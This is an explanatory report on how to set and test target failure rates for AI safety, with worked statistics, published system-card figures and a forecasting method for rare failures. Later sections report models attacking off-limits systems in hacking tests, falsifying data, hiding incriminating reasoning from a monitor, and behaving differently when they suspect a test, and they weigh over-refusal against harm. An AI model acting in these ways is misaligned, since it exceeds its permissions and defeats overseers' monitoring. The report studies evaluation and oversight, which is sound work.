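A developer can usually reduce harmful answers by making the model or its filters stricter, but this also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose people ask the model in the weapons example 5 million harmless questions a day about biology and chemistry. The developer finds a stricter setting that cuts the failure rate on weapons requests from 100 in a million to 2.7 in a million, but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of the harmless questions.

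The change would prevent about 3.5 attempted attacks a year and cause about 18 million unnecessary refusals, or about 5 million for each attempt prevented. Cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten would prevent only 0.09 more attempts a year. If that cut also caused 18 million unnecessary refusals, there would be about 200 million for each attempt prevented.

To weigh the unnecessary refusals against the harm prevented, suppose each one wastes five minutes. If one attempt in 1,000 kills 1,000 people, preventing an attempt saves one life on average. The original change then wastes nearly 50 years of people's time per life saved, which is arguably worth it. The further reduction wastes about 1,900 years per life saved, which is much harder to justify. Unnecessary refusals could also do harm beyond the lost time, such as by holding up someone's medical research.

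Regulators often set two limits for this kind of tradeoff. As Koessler and colleagues explain, risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In British nuclear regulation, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A developer could set an upper limit for weapons requests of one attempt let through a year (a failure rate of 2.7 in 100,000) and stop making its filters stricter at one let through every 100 years (2.7 in 10 million).

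Some regulators also give extra weight to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry has a limit of one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and one in 10 million for one that kills 100. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but has to be 100 times rarer. A developer that agreed with this approach might choose the stricter filter even though it looks too expensive per life saved.

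### Severity tiers

A single target for all refusals, like a single target for all sycophancy, can be met even when the model fails often on the most serious cases. If a model refuses 99.9% of 10,000 harmful test requests, it fails on ten. If all ten are among the 100 requests about weapons, the most dangerous in the test, the model has helped with 10% of those.

It is better to sort failures into tiers by how much harm they could do and calculate a target for each tier. The table does this for four kinds of failure, again with invented inputs.

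| Failure | Relevant requests per year | Chance that a failure leads to harm | Tolerable harmful events per year | Target failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives usable help with a weapon that could kill many people | 3.65 million | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 2.7 in a million |
| Agrees with a vulnerable person's dangerous plan | 3.65 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| Writes a phishing email | 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
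| Flatters a user about something minor | 50 per user | Every time | 1 per user | 1 in 50 |

The phishing target is stricter than the one for vulnerable people because, under the table's assumptions, a phishing email is 1,000 times as likely to lead to harm. Losing money is usually less serious than losing one's health, but severity only determines how many harmful events are tolerable. The target also depends on how often people make the request and what they do with the answer.

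Adding tiers can accidentally loosen the standard. If a company replaces a limit of one attempt in ten years for all weapons with the same limit for each of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, it triples the total it tolerates. US regulators faced the same problem with rocket launches. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. When they merged these into one limit, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90.

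The assessor should also assign each test request to a tier before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, the assessor may be tempted to classify an embarrassing failure as minor.

### Harm, human performance or added risk

The calculations so far start from the total amount of harm people will tolerate. The best argument for this approach is that victims care whether they are harmed, not how the model compares with a chemist or a search engine. The approach also lets a company compare very different behaviors. If both phishing and bad medical advice can cost people money, the company can see which does more damage and work on that. The main objection is that the harm estimates are so poor that a company could pick whichever inputs give it a comfortable target. Koessler and colleagues share this worry, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors.

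Another approach is to require the model to fail no more often than a human professional. If pharmacists gave wrong advice once in 200 questions and a model did so once in 500, a patient who switched to the model would be safer. Society already accepts the pharmacists' error rate, and assessors could measure it without predicting what patients do next.

A model that fails less often than a human can still do more harm. If a model makes mistakes 40% as often as a pharmacist, but people ask it ten times as many questions, they will get four times as many wrong answers. A model that is wrong about a drug may also mislead everyone who asks about it, while a pharmacist would mislead only their own customers. Some behaviors have no useful human rate for comparison. For example, nobody records how often chemists agree to help strangers make weapons.

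When developers compare models with people, they are often measuring what the models can do. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave 15% as a possible threshold on a test of practical virology, alongside expert virologists' average score of 22.1%. That comparison measures how much dangerous knowledge a model has, but not how often the model refuses to share it.

The third approach counts only the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists. If anyone can find some information in a library, refusing to repeat it protects almost nobody and annoys people with good reasons to ask. Koessler and colleagues generally favor counting added risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They want companies to express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

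Deciding what to compare the model with is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found that different developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. A comparison that shifts over time can hide growing danger, as with Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, the risk could be 6.7 times as high after 20 releases. Koessler and colleagues add that a company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

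The assessor should probably use added risk to estimate the chance that a failure leads to harm, and total harm to set the tolerance. The weapons example does this by counting only attacks that would not have happened without the model's help. Added risk should be measured against conditions at a fixed date, preferably before capable models were widely available. Human error rates are more useful for behaviors such as giving medical or legal advice, where people would otherwise ask a professional, as long as the assessor also considers the total number of errors.

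### What companies and regulators have published

By 2025 many developers had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. In a typical example from a METR template, the unacceptable level is reached when a model can carry out cyberattacks like a nation-state's without human help, for no more than human experts would cost. These policies rarely work like the formula above.

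A company can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs safeguards, but it still has to decide how often those safeguards may fail, and the METR example doesn't specify a rate.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, said that the company would deploy a system only if it met two criteria. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to lie, had to be below 1 in 2. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits in December and repeated a plan to add more.

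These limits were very weak. A model that failed on 1 in 20 of the weapons requests in the worked case, a failure rate about 18,000 times the target, would help about 500 times a day and cause about 1,800 attempted attacks a year. The comparison is rough because the questions on xAI's test may be less dangerous than the requests in the example. The MASK limit allowed a model to lie in 49% of the test's scenarios.

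*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about the August version, called the limits "near-meaningless" and argued that meeting them was little evidence of safety. It also complained that xAI hadn't said whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. When xAI released a coding model, the company played down the MASK result on the grounds that few people would use the model as a general assistant, although its framework made no exception for coding models.

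In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. "Almost all" may be enough to meet a failure rate limit of 1 in 20, but it could fall far short of a limit of 2.7 in a million.

xAI had dropped both numbers by the end of June. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says the company considers risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgment of the evidence, but gives no values for any of them. This seems like a step backward. The old limits were very loose, but critics could at least ask whether xAI had met them, and outsiders can't check a model against an unstated limit.

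The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't state an acceptable failure rate either. The Code helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign it agree to base development and release decisions on whether they judge the risks acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The company must set in advance measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, so that it can't relax its standards just before a release.

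The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss what a model can do or people who get around its safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out. A company can also describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical" without giving a probability.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, use these limits to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds until risk estimates improve. They don't propose a number for AI. They would prefer regulators to set the limits, because the public bears much of the risk and companies have an incentive to accept too much of it. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues' list of open problems still included how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm.

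This caution is reasonable when deciding whether to release a model, but it shouldn't stop companies from publishing target failure rates. A company that releases a model accepts some failure rate whether or not it writes one down. Publishing the target and its inputs would let other people find the weakest assumption and argue about it.

### How many nines AI needs

People who argue about how reliable AI should be often have different failures in mind. *Five Nine Problems*, an engineer's blog post, describes AI as designed to fail occasionally in return for amazing results when it works. The engineer thinks this is a great way to build a product quickly but a poor fit for problems that need five nines (99.999%) of reliability or more.

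*AI demands unprecedented reliability* takes a much stricter position. It argues that societies are coming to depend on AI for vital functions, and that optimistic arguments about AI don't support the level of reliability this requires. It compares AI to the potato in Ireland, which seemed like a perfect crop until blight destroyed it.

People also disagree about whether other industries' methods can deliver that reliability. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was a very dumb mistake. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One reader praised the post for explaining why those practices are hard to transfer to AI. Another pointed out that developers already write long specifications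 of how current models should behave, a practice engineers recommend.

The formula can settle part of this argument, since two nines of reliability (99%) may be enough for one behavior while another needs more than five (99.999%). But for a disaster that humanity could not recover from, the tolerable number of events is so close to zero that no one could test whether a model meets the target.

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* also warns that "If your technique mostly works, it will surely fail." This is nearly true even of a model that fails once in a million requests, which has about a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year with 3.65 million weapons requests. Under the assumptions in the worked case, though, the chance that its failures lead to an attempted attack that year is only about 4%.

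## Showing by testing that the average rate is low

The simplest way to check a model against a target failure rate is to give it many requests that resemble ordinary use and count the failures. Even if there are none, the failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests will handle 1,000 requests without a failure about 90% of the time. But a long run without failures limits how high the rate could plausibly be.

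### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would make that chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, because that also depends on what we knew about the model beforehand.

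If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The chance of seeing at most one failure is roughly e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.7. The table shows how many trials an assessor needs to support each target.

| Target | Failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nines | 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Three nines | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
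| Four nines | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Five nines | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Six nines | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Before starting, the assessor should choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. Suppose an assessor plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension after a new failure raises the chance of passing a bad model.

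A short test can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as a three-nines target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good models. With 17,000 trials and up to ten failures allowed, the same model would pass about 76% of the time, and a model that only just met the target would still pass about 5% of the time.

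The targets calculated earlier from invented inputs would need tests of very different sizes. The target of 1 in 50 for minor flattery needs only 150 trials with no failures, and the target of 1 in 1,000 for phishing emails needs 3,000. The weapons target of 2.7 in a million needs about 1.1 million, and each trial has to be a serious request for help with a weapon. Few testers could write that many different realistic requests, so testers have to estimate such a low rate in other ways.

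### Many answers from few prompts

Sampling a million answers is much easier than writing a million prompts. The three million answers that Angell and colleagues sampled from each model, for example, came from only 313 requests. But the rule of three assumes independent trials, and answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so 100 safe answers to one prompt are little evidence of how the model handles prompts nobody tried.

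Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers to one prompt are. ρ is zero if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, and one if each prompt either always fails or never does. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent trials that would provide the same information.

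Suppose testers draw 300 prompts from ordinary use, sample 100 answers to each, and see no failures in the 30,000 answers. If they treated the answers as independent, they would report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. But suppose one in 200 ordinary prompts has an elicitation probability of 20%, and the rest never fail. The true failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, and ρ is about 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the 30,000 answers are equivalent to only about 1,440 independent trials and support a bound of about 1 in 480.

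The testers in this example could easily be misled. There is a 22% chance that none of their 300 prompts is of the dangerous kind, in which case they would see no failures however many times they repeated each prompt. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the test could never provide more information than 1,500 independent trials. If the testers instead sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, the total would still be 30,000 answers, but they would provide as much information as about 10,700 independent trials.

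Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because there are no failures to compare. An older model that fails more often can provide an estimate, though the new model's failures may cluster differently. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is one and count each prompt once, which would make the bound in the example 1%.

Prompts can also be too similar, for instance if one person wrote them all or if they are translations of the same list. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, its failures on several topics were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or roleplay. A test set with few requests of that kind would miss many of the model's failures, even with thousands of prompts.

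Long conversations raise the same issue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user talks to the model about subjects such as self-harm, and reports the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's policies. Twenty messages from one conversation share a user and a history, so they shouldn't count as 20 independent trials.

### When the judge makes mistakes

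The judge in a large test is usually a model, because people can't read 100,000 answers. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

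The judge flags 1.09% of answers as failures, about 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged answers are real failures. The judge is right about 99% of the time, but there are so many more good answers than bad ones that its mistakes on good answers far outnumber the real failures it catches.

If testers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the result:

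true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. The correction works well when failures are common. If a judge with the same error rates reports 20%, the corrected figure is about 21%, and a small mistake in estimating the false-alarm rate barely changes it.

Correcting for false alarms becomes unreliable when the true failure rate is much lower than the false-alarm rate, as it often is for a behavior that someone wants to call solved. If testers believe the false-alarm rate is 1% but it is really 1.1%, they would calculate a failure rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it is really 0.9%, they would calculate a negative failure rate. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, testers would have to check about 38,000 good answers by hand, and even that wouldn't be precise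 enough in this example.

The formula is also useless if the judge flags failures only slightly more often than good answers, because the divisor is then close to zero. It gives the wrong answer if testers measured the judge's mistakes on different material from the answers being tested. A judge that catches 90% of blatant failures in a practice set may catch far fewer of the subtle ones that a well-trained model still produces.

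A better approach is to have people check the flagged answers. In the example, they would read 1,089 answers and find the 90 real failures, without needing to know the false-alarm rate. If there are too many flagged answers to read, they can check a random sample and multiply the fraction that are real failures by the total number flagged.

Finding the failures that the judge missed is harder. Only about one unflagged answer in 9,900 is a failure, so people who checked 1,000 of them would probably find none. If they found none, the rule of three says that up to 0.3% of the unflagged answers could be failures, which is three times the true rate among all answers. Testers can instead plant known failures among the answers and count how many the judge catches, but this helps only if the planted failures resemble the real ones.

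A judge that misses failures also raises the upper bound given by the rule of three. If the judge catches 90% of failures and flags nothing in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (0.9 × 3,000), or 0.11%. If it catches only half, the bound is 0.2%.

### Refusal rates in published system cards

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of single-message requests that violated the company's policies. Its failure rate was therefore 1.24%, slightly above the 1% that two nines allows. It also refused 0.08% (±0.09 percentage points) of harmless requests on sensitive topics.

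The margin of error on the 0.08% over-refusal rate extends down to −0.01%, which is impossible. The usual formula works poorly when there are only a few failures. If this margin and the one for harmful requests are both 95% margins, they imply about 5,600 responses to harmful requests and about 3,800 to harmless ones, so the 0.08% would come from about three refusals. A method suited to rare events would give a range of roughly 0.02% to 0.23%. Opus 4.1 clearly refused few of these harmless requests, but the result doesn't establish three nines, because the true rate could be above 0.1%.

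The margin on the 1.24% is also too narrow if it leaves out the judge's mistakes, as is common. If the judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, the true rate would be about 0.27%. If it caught only 60% of failures and wrongly flagged no good answers, the true rate would be about 2.1%. Both rates are well outside the stated range of 0.95% to 1.53%.

In July 2026 Anthropic published comparable figures for Opus 5 and four other recent models. It tested them on the API, the service that software developers use, without added instructions. It also tested them with the instructions that Claude receives on claude.ai, where Mythos 5 is not available. The table gives failure rates rather than success rates.

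| Model | Harmful requests, API | Harmful requests, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | n/a | 0.03% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

These failure rates are mostly higher than Opus 4.1's, but they don't show that the newer models are less safe. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 only in English, whereas the 2026 results cover seven languages, and the company regularly changes its test prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic also introduced harder tests of its safeguards with Claude Opus 4.6. To find out whether a model has improved, testers would have to run the old and new versions on the same prompts.

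The rates have stayed near this level since. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 handled harmful requests slightly worse than Opus 5 did, mainly those about illegal substances, and rarely refused harmless ones. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Anthropic says Opus 5 did slightly worse than other recent models on the API mainly because its answers about illegal substances and disordered eating sometimes gave more practical detail than they should have. In some conversations about disordered eating, for example, it gave the user personal numeric targets. The overall rate of 3.66% is an average over 16 policy areas, so the rate for weapons requests could be much higher or much lower.

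The claude.ai results also show that stricter behavior can mean more unnecessary refusals. Opus 5's failure rate on harmful requests was 2.2 percentage points lower there than on the API, but its refusal rate on harmless ones was 0.38 points higher. The net effect depends on how often people make each kind of request. If sensitive but harmless requests are 100 times as common as harmful ones, the stricter behavior causes about 17 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. Some of the difference may instead arise because the model always reasons before answering on claude.ai but doesn't always do so on the API.

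These Opus 5 results don't include the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, such as systems that check conversations as they happen. Those safeguards should stop some of the harmful answers. They can also block harmless requests that the model would have answered, so the over-refusal rates in the table may be lower than the rates users experience.

### Easy tests and hard tests

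A test is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. In Anthropic's child-safety test, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 100.00% of single-message requests, as did three other models in the table. Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% on the API with a margin of error of 0.05 points, which implies roughly 7,700 responses. If Opus 5 faced the same number, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on its failure rate.

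That bound would be impressive only if the test requests were like the ones the model gets in practice, where a person who wants this kind of help may approach the subject gradually and give an innocent reason. When Anthropic used a simulated user to steer longer conversations toward harm, Opus 5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 86% of them on the API and in 99% with the claude.ai instructions.

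People often dismiss the last few failures on a saturated test as mistakes in the test itself. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this for 15 popular tests of skills such as math and reading. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the tests, more than half of the apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions.

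But some of the remaining failures were real. On most of the cleaned-up tests, no model got every question right, and some mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make these mistakes. Labeling errors can affect safety tests too. If 1% of the labels are wrong, testers can't tell a model with three nines from one with four until they have checked each apparent failure.

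OpenAI dealt with saturation by making its tests harder. It built its Production Benchmarks from conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI says the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. It gives a similar warning about its factual accuracy test, which uses conversations where ChatGPT users had reported a mistake.

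Hard tests are useful for finding weaknesses and measuring progress, but we can't calculate a model's average failure rate from them without knowing how common the hard cases are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as those in the test, and the model fails in 5% of these. These failures add only 0.005% to its average failure rate. If testers also find no failures in 3,000 ordinary conversations, those could still add as much as 0.1%. Nearly all the uncertainty about the average comes from the ordinary conversations, so a developer that wants to show a low average rate has to test a large random sample of them.

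### Rates from real use

A developer that monitors real use doesn't have to guess what people will ask or how often. The safeguards are also running, so the measured failure rate applies to the whole product rather than the model alone. But a failure may already have hurt someone by the time the developer finds it.

These rates are usually much lower than those from tests of harmful requests, mainly because the denominator includes ordinary use, in which the model had little reason to misbehave. For example, Anthropic's rate of under 0.01% for Opus 5 was a share of all monitored completions.

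Exchanges in real use also don't come labeled as safe or unsafe, so the measured rate depends heavily on the monitor. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checked a billion exchanges a day would raise about a million false alarms. A change in the number of alarms can be hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its products. The drop alone doesn't show whether the classifiers raised fewer false alarms or missed more harmful requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the blocks it removed had been unnecessary.

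OpenAI used a method between testing and monitoring to estimate how GPT-6 Astra would behave as a coding agent. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had previously given to coding agents and had Astra replace the final turn of each conversation. Another model simulated the software tools, so Astra's actions had no real effects. A monitor read Astra's reasoning and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. A 3 is for behavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

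OpenAI reported 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4. The level-3 rate is 0.063% of tasks, with a 95% range of about 0.04% to 0.09% if the tasks were independent. For level-4 flags, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000. Milder misbehavior was flagged at level 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, and counting those flags as failures too would make the rate about 200 times as high.

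False alarms can't have inflated the 0.063% by much in absolute terms, since there were only 34 flags. Missed failures are a bigger concern. If the monitor caught half of the serious misbehavior, the true rate would be about 0.13%. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor reads. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol on the same tasks, but some of that drop could be due to misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects.

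The failure rate in real use may also differ from the rate in the simulation. Each trial covered only the last turn of a task, so the share of whole tasks with a serious failure could be higher. OpenAI's employees may also use the agent differently from its customers, and the company cautions against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside OpenAI. The simulation was fairly realistic, though. When a judge had to pick the real version of a task from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

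On 9.6% of the tasks, Astra nevertheless mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, but a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. The problem may be growing, since Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models.

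### When testers see no failures

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution applied, among other results, to a test in which Astra tried to solve very difficult hacking challenges and could cheat by breaking into a nearby system that was off limits. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI noted that the test covered only two planted systems, in unusually hard challenges.

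More runs of the same test tighten the bound only for the task being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 when the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for the version with the explanation. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's behavior in general, because Apollo had little time and the model often mentioned that it might be in a test.

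The UK AI Security Institute's results show how much the setting can matter. Like OpenAI, it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges and checked whether the model attacked anything outside the assignment, but it used a simulated internet where the model could target open-source software projects. Astra went outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't know how much this affected its choices. Still, an assessor who had seen only OpenAI's clean result would have had no reason to expect a rate of 12% in such a similar test.

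## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Testers can only count failures that happen during the test. For a target as strict as the one for weapons, they need a way to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in it.

A model's failures can be rare in two ways. It may fail almost every time on a few unusual inputs and never on the rest, or it may fail on many inputs but only once in thousands of answers to each. Sampling more answers to each test input can reveal the second kind of failure, but not a dangerous input that is missing from the test.

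### What repeated sampling reveals

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on the StrongREJECT requests. In all five, sampling 10,000 answers per request exposed failures that a single answer per request missed. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
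| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after 1,000 answers to each.

The last column shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. If Llama-3.1-8B had given exactly one harmful answer to each of the 74% of requests, its failure rate would have been about one in 13,500 answers. The real rate was probably higher, because some requests may have produced hundreds of harmful answers, but we can't calculate it from the 74%.

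Other researchers have found hidden failures with far fewer answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models, including GPT-4o, on 90 prompts, repeating each prompt up to 100 times. Every model failed at least once on more prompts than it did when it answered each prompt only three times.

The comparison between models depended heavily on the definition of failure. At temperature zero, Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful answers counted, 11 times as often if other failures to refuse counted too, and 2.5 times as often if gibberish also counted.

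*The Instability of Safety* compared four small models using a single judge. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the harmful prompts got different decisions across 20 runs. It recommends up to ten answers per prompt. That is enough to learn what a model usually does, but a failure with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in ten answers.

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports much higher attack success rates when testers repeat an unchanged harmful prompt 100 times than when they try it once. But some answers that scored as successes were incoherent text containing words related to the request.

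Even with a perfect judge, measuring failure rates by repeated sampling soon becomes impractical as the rates get lower. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about ten million trials. Doing this separately for each of 313 requests would take about three billion.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

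Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst query will be in a large deployment from the worst queries in a much smaller test. They convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher score means a more dangerous query. The forecast then takes five steps:

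1. Draw a test set, say 1,000 queries, from the same distribution as the queries the model will get in use, and measure each query's elicitation probability.
2. Convert the probabilities to scores and keep the ten highest.
3. Match each score to the share of the test's queries that score at least as high. For the highest score this is 1 in 1,000, and for the tenth highest it is 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b.
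5. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, set the share to 1/*n*. This gives a score of −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth-worst has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If the other eight fall on the line between them, the forecast looks like this.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
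|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The score rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A tester whose worst query failed 1 time in 10,000 would therefore expect a deployment with a million queries to include one that fails about 7% of the time.

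The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with other patterns in language models that the scores should behave this way, but they don't prove it, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

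Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 different queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used small subsets of these queries to forecast how bad the worst query in larger subsets would be, then compared the forecast with the true result.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so a large relative error could be a small absolute one.

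The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. This mistake is more dangerous than forecasting too high, because a developer might release a model because of it. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling answers and judging them. This takes little compute because the probability comes directly from the model's token probabilities, but it leaves out every other way the model could give the same information.

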